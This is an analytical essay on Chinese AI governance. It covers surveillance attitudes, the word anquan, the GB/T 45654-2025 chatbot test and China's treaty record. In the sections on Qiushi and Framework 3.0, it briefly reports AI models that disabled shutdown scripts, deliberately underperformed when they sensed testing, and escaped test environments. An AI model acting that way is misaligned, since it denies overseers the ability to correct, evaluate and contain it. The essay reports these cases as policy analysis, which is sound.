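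Respondents were volunteers recruited through apps and offered vouchers or similar rewards, so they probably liked technology more than most people. The researchers set quotas for age and gender, and in China also for region, to make each sample resemble the country's internet users. They could not rule out that some Chinese respondents hid their views for fear of the state. Belonging to an ethnic minority made no significant difference to acceptance in any of the four countries, but the researchers give no separate figure for Uyghurs, who have the most reason to be careful about what they say.

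Approval also depends on what people know. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao studied local social credit schemes, which reward and punish people for their conduct and which surveys had found to be popular. In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three elite Chinese universities into four groups. One group read about a drunk driver being punished under the system for causing an accident, another read about someone being punished for criticising the government, and a third read about both. The control group read neither.

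Stanford SCCEI's research summary *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that learning about the political punishment reduced support by 12 per cent, from an average of about 7.5 out of 10. The effect was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, perhaps because everyone had already heard that side of the story. The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from China's three main state media outlets. Only 2.8 per cent were at all negative, and a single sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression.

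A fall of 12 per cent is significant, but it leaves support at roughly 6.6 out of 10. Most of these students still approved of the system after learning that it could punish a critic. They were also an educated elite, and the scheme they were asked about mostly shares data between offices and makes little use of advanced algorithms, so the result may not apply to police cameras.

A second experiment had a similar result. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, showed 1,600 people in China different descriptions of the system. A critical Western account reduced support only when respondents also learned that the system monitored social behaviour, not when they thought it dealt with money. People seem to distinguish between policing financial dishonesty and monitoring everyone's behaviour.

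Researchers use list experiments to gauge how far such answers can be trusted. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report how many are true, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". If the second group's average is 0.66 higher, about 66 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed an opinion. Researchers then compare this figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

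Robinson and Tannenberg ran four such experiments online in China and report in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* that people overstated their support on all four measures. Other studies differ on the size of the overstatement. *Support for government in China*, a review of this research by the commentator Hickel, cites a 2016 study that found a gap of only four percentage points. The later experiments in the review put support for the national government or its leaders at between 62 and 77 per cent, well below the usual survey figures of around 90 per cent but still a clear majority.

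These experiments measured support for the government, not its cameras, so nobody can simply subtract the difference from Kostka's results. But only 51 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted government face recognition, so if even a few of them answered out of caution, there was no real majority in favour.

The evidence therefore suggests that many Chinese people sincerely accept a good deal of surveillance, partly because they hear little about its political uses. It does not show that they have agreed to the methods used in Xinjiang. Even well-informed approval by a large majority would do little to justify those methods, because that majority would not be the people the police detain.

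### What about Western surveillance?

Defenders of Beijing often reply that Western states also watch and profile their citizens, and they can cite many examples. Kostka and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2019 the United States had 15.3 surveillance cameras for every 100 people and China had 14.4. The FBI could search a database of 641 million face images without a warrant, and large British police forces were using live face recognition. CGTN mentions American prisons that use AI to monitor inmates' calls. After the September 2001 attacks, the New York police ran a secret unit that mapped the city's Muslim neighbourhoods, mosques and cafés.

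This reply seriously weakens some criticisms. Someone who objects to China's cameras only because there are so many should object to America's as well. A government that buys face recognition for its own police cannot treat the technology as proof that China is acting in bad faith. Western promises about rights and AI deserve the same test, and some would fail it.

But the reply does not address whether China has kept to its own standards. If the New York police discriminated against Muslims, that is a reason to condemn them, but it does not make an ethnicity alarm in central China compatible with a promise to avoid ethnic discrimination.

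What people can do about the surveillance also differs. The Associated Press revealed the New York unit, and the police closed it in 2014 and settled lawsuits over its surveillance. In Britain, a Cardiff man, Edward Bridges, sued South Wales Police for scanning his face. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on appeal a year later, when the court ruled the force's use of AI unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watch list. The victory was limited, since the force later resumed scanning under revised rules, but the force did have to respond to the ruling.

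### Deceit, different meanings or different audiences?

China's conduct contradicts its own standards most clearly on ethnic discrimination and the detentions in Xinjiang. Its privacy laws and promises contain exceptions wide enough to permit most of what the police do. Beijing's position on wellbeing and development is coherent, and many Chinese citizens appear to share it. The remaining gap has three main explanations, which imply different ways of reading official Chinese texts.

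The harshest explanation is deceit, meaning that officials know the police do not act as the texts describe but want foreigners to believe they do. The best evidence for this concerns the camps, where the government's public account contradicted its secret orders to staff. There is no comparable evidence about the AI texts, such as a leaked drafting instruction showing that diplomats chose a phrase because they expected readers to misunderstand it.

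Another possibility is that Beijing is sincere but means something different by "people-centered". Wang Yi's defence of the Xinjiang policy in a speech on "people-centered" rights supports this, as does state media's pride in police robots and falling crime. But this explanation is probably incomplete, because it gives state media little reason to keep so quiet about the political side of surveillance.

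The third explanation is that different offices write for different readers. GPPi's *China's white paper on human rights* (2016), from a Berlin think tank, traces the first such paper, published in 1991, to the Party's propaganda apparatus. Zhu Muzhi, the official in charge, also oversaw propaganda aimed at foreign journalists, businessmen and tourists. This arrangement has partly survived, since the State Council Information Office and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs led the drafting of the 2026 action plan, although much of it concerns the police, courts and prisons. Huang similarly describes China's image abroad and its control of information at home as two "somewhat independent" problems, and thinks the first has dominated its AI diplomacy.

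This third explanation probably accounts best for the clauses on bias and privacy, which resemble Western texts and have had little visible effect on the police. But the language is not aimed only at foreign readers, since People's Daily printed Xi's Shanghai speech for Chinese readers and the white papers circulate in Chinese. Different explanations can also be true of different people, such as a diplomat who sincerely believes the language and a police chief who has never read it.

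Some evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If the Ministry of Public Security ordered local bureaus to stop using ethnicity alarms and cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, that would count against both deceit and the idea that the text was only for foreigners. Systematic differences between the Chinese and English versions of a promise would suggest that they were written for separate audiences. Foreign negotiators could also propose adding "including by the police" to a clause on discrimination. A government that understood the clause differently would probably object and explain why, which would at least show what it thought it had promised. Easy agreement would be harder to interpret, because a government might also sign a clause it meant to ignore.

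## What has China promised on catastrophic AI risk, and what does it mean by "safety"?

China has warned about catastrophic AI risk many times, but it has promised little that another government could hold it to. None of its promises is a treaty, and none lets outsiders inspect a Chinese laboratory. The meaning of most of them also depends on the word *anquan*, which Chinese officials use both for keeping an AI system under control and for keeping a chatbot from criticising the Party.

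### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023 China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, where China's presence was controversial. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They mentioned biotechnology, cybersecurity and the difficulty of controlling such models. The declaration also touches on disinformation, but it is not about censorship. It is weak because the governments agreed only to study the risks together and develop their own policies, without ruling out building or using any kind of AI.

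Chinese diplomats were already using similar language. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this speech and many others. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, looked for statements that showed a wish to cooperate. Its memo is therefore a useful record of Chinese officials' statements, but a poor guide to whether they acted on them.

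China made its most specific promise in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise has nothing to do with speech, and a violation would be easy to define. But it covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise the officer who makes the decision. The understanding has no inspection system, and both leaders probably gave up little, since neither had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

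The 2025 Action Plan is vaguer. Its safety clauses endorse risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, to build "a widely recognized safety governance framework". A government could support all of this while working only on fraud and fake videos, and not on catastrophic risks.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The speech has no legal force, but Chinese officials treat the leader's words as instructions. Two months later, a government standards committee repeated this passage almost word for word in its guidance on AI safety.

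Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks used the same formula, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Without a published definition of a guardrail, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement. The two presidents were also far apart on wider rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

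China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. Its absence is weak evidence of indifference to AI risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, and TNW reported that the text commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk.

### What the Party's journal wrote

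The most alarming official language came a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, in an essay by Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* (2026), the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in AI's abilities, such systems might develop unintended goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development.

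A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November called for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but did not name any. It also rejected a single regulatory model for all countries and proposed starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Starting there might build trust, but it would postpone the limits that matter most for catastrophic risk.

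In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had also used the danger to criticise the United States. It discussed two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed America's market-led approach and limited attention to safety. But Chinese models have similar problems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test in August.

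### Three versions of a safety framework

China's most detailed writing on extreme risk is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafts under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, Framework 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

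Framework 2.0 also warns that AI could make it harder to control who knows how to build missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The concern is that terrorists could obtain such knowledge from AI systems, and the framework advises developers to exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data. For runaway systems, it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

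By September 2026, some of these dangers had been reported in real models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and that others recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of the test environment and entered real systems. The committee wants research towards agreed guidelines for "catastrophic" AI risks. It also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

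Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The framework therefore doesn't oblige a Chinese company to follow its passage on weapons data, though a regulator might treat the company less favourably for ignoring it.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), by the same researchers,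 describes its experts as apparently sincere about catastrophic risk, but suggests that the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice abroad.

Elmgren and colleagues reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

### One word for safety and security

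The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), which English speakers usually distinguish. It can describe a factory's safety record or a country's security policy. Xi's national security doctrine, which he introduced in 2014, has as its foundation "political security", which includes the Party's hold on power.

TC260 uses the word just as broadly. In Framework 3.0, the committee's list of *anquan* risks includes both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. An American official would probably call only the first an AI safety problem. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, described Framework 2.0 as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily (2025).

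Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure this difference in meaning. They calculated which words tended to appear within 15 words of "safety" or *anquan* in official AI policy texts from China, the European Union and the United States, published between 2023 and 2025. Their score is 0 when two words appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always appear together. In the Chinese texts, "stability" scored highest, at 0.24. "Health" scored highest in the European texts, at 0.52, and "robustness" in the American ones, at 0.38.

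Guo and Zhang conclude that in Chinese policy *anquan* means maintaining social order, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. "Evaluation" and "rights and interests" scored almost as high as "stability", at about 0.23 each. "Stability" also appeared in only 128 of the 2,294 stretches of text that contained *anquan*, or about 6 per cent, and it can be a technical word, as when a company promises stable service. The study is better evidence that the three governments use different words around "safety" than that the Chinese word has a single political meaning. It also covers only what officials wrote, so it doesn't show what they enforced.

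### How a chatbot passes its safety test

The practical meaning of "safety" is clearer in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for companies that offer chatbots and other generative AI to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its official English title refers to "security requirements", but translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because most of the text concerns unintended problems. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

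An appendix to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is formally titled, lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
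| Commercial violations | 5 | Stealing trade secrets, copyright infringement |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The order of the list reflects political priorities, although foreign companies also filter out much of what it covers, including pornography and ethnic hatred. None of the 31 entries mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or an AI system escaping control. A regulator could stretch "promotion of terrorism" to cover instructions for making a nerve agent, but a company that followed the list literally might never test for them.

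Companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. For an assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, such as obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked.

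A third bank, however, has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in a way that its testers find acceptable, rather than avoid the subject.

These pass rates make sense for offensive or false content, where a few bad answers do limited damage. They would be far too loose for catastrophic misuse, because a model could fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, and one good set of instructions for a lethal virus could be enough for a disaster. The standard also applies only to public services, so it would not cover a powerful model that a company used only inside its own laboratory, even though a loss of control could begin there too.

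The T in the standard's name marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But one of its stated purposes is to support "filing", the registration with the CAC that a company must complete to launch a public AI service legally. This gives the 31 risks much more practical force than anything in the safety framework.

### Does concern about extreme risk change what "safety" means?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, thinks Western researchers have mistaken shared vocabulary for agreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw as evidence of a common concern about catastrophic risk. Colville replies that ten of the 17 helped write the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, so they probably understood "safety" largely as that standard does.

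Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped to produce. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy as a way of "undermining national unity". Even academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead. The third named some programmes but added official ones and a reminder about national unity. Three answers are a small sample, but they fit what one would expect if companies were preparing for such a test.

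Sheehan and Singer agree with some of this. They write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. But they argue that officials are also beginning to take worries about weapons and loss of control seriously.

The wording of the texts supports both sides:

| Passage | Where it appears | What it can refer to |
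|---|---|---|
| Keeping material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data | Framework 2.0 | Weapons misuse only |
| Models that disable a shutdown script or hide their abilities from testers | Framework 3.0 | Loss of control only |
| Incitement to overthrow the socialist system | GB/T 45654-2025 | Speech only |
| Harming the national image | GB/T 45654-2025 | Speech only |
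| "Circuit breakers and one-click control" | Framework 2.0 | Stopping a runaway system, or silencing a chatbot in a political crisis |
| AI that is "secure and controllable" | Xi's Shanghai speech | Almost any of these |
| AI "always under human control" | Xi's speech and Framework 3.0 | Probably loss of control, though the humans in charge may be Party officials |

The passages about shutdown scripts and weapons data show that "AI safety" in China means more than censorship, as does the warning that a model may hide its abilities, which would be of no use to a censor. But every entry in the table that concerns only extreme risk comes from an advisory document, while the entries that concern only speech come from a standard tied to market access. Colville is therefore right about what companies had to do in 2025, and Sheehan and Singer are right that officials' worries went beyond those requirements.

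They differ more on whether the advice will become binding. Sheehan and Singer believe the framework is written mainly for Chinese readers, since TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and drew up a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version. This is a good argument that the framework matters at home. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 concerned the labelling of AI-generated content, so the plan again moved fastest on information.

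According to an official commentary that Colville quotes in a later article for the China Media Project, Framework 2.0 would help to "gain international trust" and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. This commercial motive is a reason for caution, but it does not by itself make a promise empty. A company that wants foreign customers has good reason to do real safety work, provided those customers can tell whether the work is real.

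The best sign since then that Sheehan and Singer may be right came in May 2026, when the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That could describe an agent copying itself across the internet, but also one that books the wrong flight, so the guidelines come closer to covering catastrophic risk but don't clearly do so.

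### Wording that would remove the ambiguity

When a Chinese official promises "AI safety" without further detail, an outsider can safely assume that this includes control of political content, because that is where China has developed detailed tests and tied them to filing. The official may well also mean extreme risks, especially since 2025. But the phrase alone does not commit China to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or to stop training one that resists shutdown.

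A joint text could avoid the problem by naming the behaviour it is meant to prevent. For example:

> Each party will prevent AI models developed on its territory, whether released or not, from giving practical help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, from copying themselves to computers outside their operators' control, and from resisting shutdown. This article does not apply to political or religious expression.

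The reference to unreleased models fills a gap in GB/T 45654-2025, and the last sentence prevents either government from citing the agreement to justify censorship. The Chinese version should list the same behaviours instead of relying on *anquan*. *Shikong* ("loss of control") would also need the list, since officials already use it for lesser failures. This approach is much narrower than that of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which wants to redefine AI safety.

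Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as practical help and how to test for it. But Beijing could hardly dismiss the terms as foreign, because TC260 has already warned about weapons knowledge, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. If Chinese negotiators rejected the clause, it would more likely be because they did not want to be bound by it.

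## Does a record of repression predict broken safety promises?

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the former British prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. In her letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

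Sunak kept China's invitation to the summit, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) describes a split in the governing Conservative Party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought the invitation looked like appeasement. Bob Seely, an MP who also wanted a tougher China policy, broadly welcomed it, though he worried that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. The government was cautious too, and invited China only to the first of the summit's two days.

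Truss predicted that China would break its promises. Sunak replied that a strategy without China would achieve little, which did not really answer her. Both could be right. His reply is a reason to invite China, but not evidence that China will comply.

Truss also combined China's record under international law with its treatment of its own citizens. That record is direct evidence of whether China would keep an international agreement, but its treatment of its citizens is relevant only if repression at home makes a government less likely to keep its promises to other countries.

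### Does a state have one reputation or several?

Sceptics usually argue from character. They say that a state that breaks its word to its own people can be expected to break its word to foreigners. China's constitution promises its citizens free speech and respect for human rights, yet the authorities detained Uyghurs in huge numbers, probably in breach of Chinese law, and told the world that the camps were schools.

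A more persuasive version of the argument relies on China's one-party institutions rather than its record of repression. In a country with independent courts and a free press, a government that secretly broke an AI agreement would have to worry about its own citizens exposing it. A Chinese engineer who discovered a breach would have nobody safe to tell. China would still lack a free press if it had treated the Uyghurs well, so anyone who already trusts it less because it is a one-party state has little reason to lower that trust much further for repression that such states commonly practise.

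In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) reject the idea that a state has a single reputation. They give the example of hiring a teenage neighbour to build a website and finding that he can barely program. You would not let him teach your daughter to code, but if he had done other jobs faithfully for years, you would still let him look after your house while you were away.

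Downs and Jones argue that the burden of keeping a promise changes over time. A recession, for instance, makes a promise of free trade harder to keep. A government breaks an agreement when the burden of keeping it outweighs the agreement's value to that government. They conclude that a breach should reduce trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect the burden of keeping both, and the government values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

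Neither condition clearly holds for Xinjiang and AI. Promises about detention and discrimination became harder for Beijing to keep when it thought its control of the region was in danger. A promise about AI safety would become harder to keep if Chinese companies fell behind American ones, or if the army wanted a model that the agreement prohibited. Beijing may also value protection from an AI disaster far more than its standing under human rights treaties, although sceptics would dispute that.

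In an example from Downs and Jones, the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements. Downs and Jones see the threats as pressure on Beijing to change its behaviour, not as a sign that Washington expected a government that abused human rights to cheat on trade. By the same reasoning, a government could exclude China from an AI summit to punish it for Xinjiang, but that would be a different argument from Truss's.

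The theory is plausible but largely untested. Downs and Jones support it with examples rather than statistics, and acknowledge that little is known about which agreements come under pressure together. They think a major security crisis could affect several kinds of agreement at once. If the Party believed its rule was in danger, for instance, it might abandon an AI agreement along with its promises to its own citizens.

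### What would Beijing gain by cheating?

Repression can help the Party stay in power, whereas an AI system that nobody can control would threaten the Party too. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, bases the case for engagement on this difference. He argues that no government wants terrorists to use a model to make a biological weapon, or wants a model running critical infrastructure to deceive its developers, whichever country built it. Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate on such dangers, and Singer thinks Britain was right to invite China to Bletchley.

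But a government that fears a disaster is still tempted to race ahead. A country that secretly breaks an agreement keeps all of any lead it gains, while everyone shares the extra danger. Suppose Beijing valued such a lead at 10 points and put its own loss in a catastrophe at 1,000. Beijing would then expect to gain from cheating whenever it believed that doing so raised the risk of catastrophe by less than 1 percentage point. Nobody knows the true risk, and officials who want the lead can usually find an expert who thinks it is very small.

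Now suppose the other side had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the breach, and its retaliation would leave Beijing 20 points worse off. The expected penalty would be 10 points, enough to cancel the gain even if Beijing thought there was no risk of catastrophe.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how a government treats its citizens and would work the same way for Washington. Racing is therefore a better argument for sceptics than repression is. China's own safety framework gives them some support, because its first priority is promoting AI innovation.

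### How much should trust fall?

To see how much a record of repression could help predict whether a state will keep an AI safety agreement, suppose 200 autocracies have signed one and half will break it. Before we know anything else about one of them, we should put the chance that it will keep the agreement at 50 per cent.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 promise-keepers repress their people, and 90 of the 100 promise-breakers do. Of these 170 repressive countries, 80 will keep the agreement. Learning that a country is repressive therefore lowers our trust only from 50 to 47 per cent, because repression is almost as common among the keepers as among the breakers.

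If only 40 of the keepers were repressive, the group would shrink to 130 and our trust would fall to 31 per cent. The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that a country keeps its promise divided by the chance that it breaks it:

> odds after = odds before × (share of keepers that repress ÷ share of breakers that repress)

The result also depends on where we start:

| Trust before learning of repression | Trust after, if 80% of keepers and 90% of breakers repress | Trust after, if 40% of keepers and 90% of breakers repress |
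|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 80% | 78% | 64% |

These percentages are illustrations, not estimates. Almost every autocracy jails some of its critics, so ordinary repression probably belongs nearer the middle column. Mass detention on the scale of Xinjiang is much rarer, and a sceptic could reasonably think it is stronger evidence. But rarity alone does not make it informative. If 2 per cent of keepers and 3 per cent of breakers had carried out such detentions, trust would fall only from 50 to 40 per cent.

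China's false account of the camps is probably better evidence that it would break safety promises than the camps themselves are, because a false report about an AI laboratory would be a similar kind of lie, told to foreigners about a place they could not inspect. But the camps and the lie are not independent reasons for distrust, because a government that runs such camps will nearly always lie about them.

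### Why autocracies sign treaties against torture

Autocracies break some of the treaties they sign. The political scientist James Vreeland found in 2008 that dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture than those that did not. He argued that where a dictator tolerates other political parties, more people challenge the regime and are tortured, but the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as joining a treaty.

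James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff offered a darker explanation in 2011. The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite torturers, so a dictator who signs it and then tortures people has more to fear if he loses power. By signing, he shows the opposition that he will do whatever it takes to stay in power. They found that authoritarian governments that signed lasted longer and faced less opposition, as their theory predicts, although this may be because rulers who already felt secure were more willing to sign.

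Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied human rights treaties more broadly, using data on repression from 1976 to 1999. They concluded in 2005 that governments often ratified the treaties for show and sometimes behaved worse afterwards. Countries with stronger links to international civil society tended to improve, but this offers little hope for China, which tightly restricts civil society groups.

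China ratified the torture convention in 1988 but refused to accept its procedure for investigating systematic torture. Vreeland's explanation fits China badly, because the Party allows no real opposition. All these explanations concern promises about how a government treats its own citizens, so they don't show that the same governments break arms agreements. But they do show that a signature means little when signing requires little of a government and nobody enforces the promise. That applies to most of what China has signed on AI safety, and to what other governments have signed.

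### The Soviet Union broke one treaty and kept another

The Soviet Union is a closer comparison, because it broke one weapons treaty while complying with another. In 1975 it became a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons. It then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly through laboratories that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

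Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the programme existed. The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that Russia took over the programme instead of dismantling it and still runs an offensive biological weapons programme, which Moscow denies.

In December 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union continued its secret biological programme throughout this period, but by June 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock.

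Soviet repression cannot explain why the Biological Weapons Convention failed and the INF Treaty worked, because the same government signed both. Inspection is probably part of the explanation, since the INF Treaty had inspectors and the biological convention had none. But Moscow also gained a great deal by keeping the INF Treaty, which removed American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, and missiles are much easier to count than germs.

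Russia's later conduct fits the same explanation. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The anthrax leak also shows that shared danger does not guarantee restraint. Soviet leaders did not want an epidemic at home, but they still built a weapon that killed their own citizens. They presumably thought they could control it.

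### China's promises on hacking and Hong Kong

China's conduct under its own agreements is better evidence than either Soviet history or Chinese policing. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies, but the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so other causes must have contributed. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American and British officials accused China of breaking its word. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and said the government had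 never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

Britain and its allies also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes. China denied that too. The attack would be a clear breach of the 2015 pledge only if its purpose was commercial, and that is much harder to prove than who carried it out. The pledge had no inspectors and no agreed way to settle such a dispute.

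Beijing's record on Hong Kong is worse. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that the territory would keep a high degree of autonomy, and freedoms including speech and assembly, for 50 years after the 1997 handover. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law that officials have used to jail opposition politicians and close newspapers. The British government declared in March 2021 that China was in continuing breach of the treaty.

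Beijing answers that Hong Kong is an internal matter, that the security law restored order, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the territory since 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance.

By Downs and Jones's standard, Hong Kong is mainly evidence about promises that limit the Party's political control. The protests made the treaty harder for the Party to keep, just as unrest made promises harder to keep in Xinjiang. But the spokesman's argument is more worrying than the breach itself, because a government that can declare one binding treaty out of date could do the same to an AI agreement on any subject.

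### Chemical and biological weapons

China has a much better record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare relevant sites and admit inspectors. In 1997 China declared that it had once run a small chemical weapons programme. *China Chemical Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce the dangers of such weapons, reports that China has since verifiably destroyed its production facilities.

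The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The People’s Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023) counts 621 on-site inspections by April 2023. The chemical industry received 475 of them, more than in any other country, and the other 146 concerned weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China by 1945. China declared 1,450 plant sites in 2023. So a government that kept UN investigators from moving freely in Xinjiang also opened its factories to foreign inspectors hundreds of times.

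The ministry claims that every inspection confirmed China's strict compliance. Routine inspectors mostly visit sites a country has declared, so these results don't rule out undeclared activity elsewhere. China has also opposed giving the inspectors more power. In 2018 it voted against a decision that led to a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and it then voted against the inspectorate's budget for five years because the budget funded this work. Beijing argues that the team goes beyond what the convention allows.

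According to NTI, the State Department accused China in its compliance report for 2001 of having an active offensive research programme and possibly a secret stockpile. By 2005 the department lacked the information to say whether such a programme existed, and in 2011 it accepted China's declaration about its past programme as accurate.

Newer accusations concern research on toxins and drugs that could be used as weapons. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, quotes an American finding that the United States "cannot certify" China's compliance. The Washington Times (2025) reports a State Department finding that China appears to be violating the convention. The first wording is much weaker, because a government can be unable to certify compliance without having found a breach.

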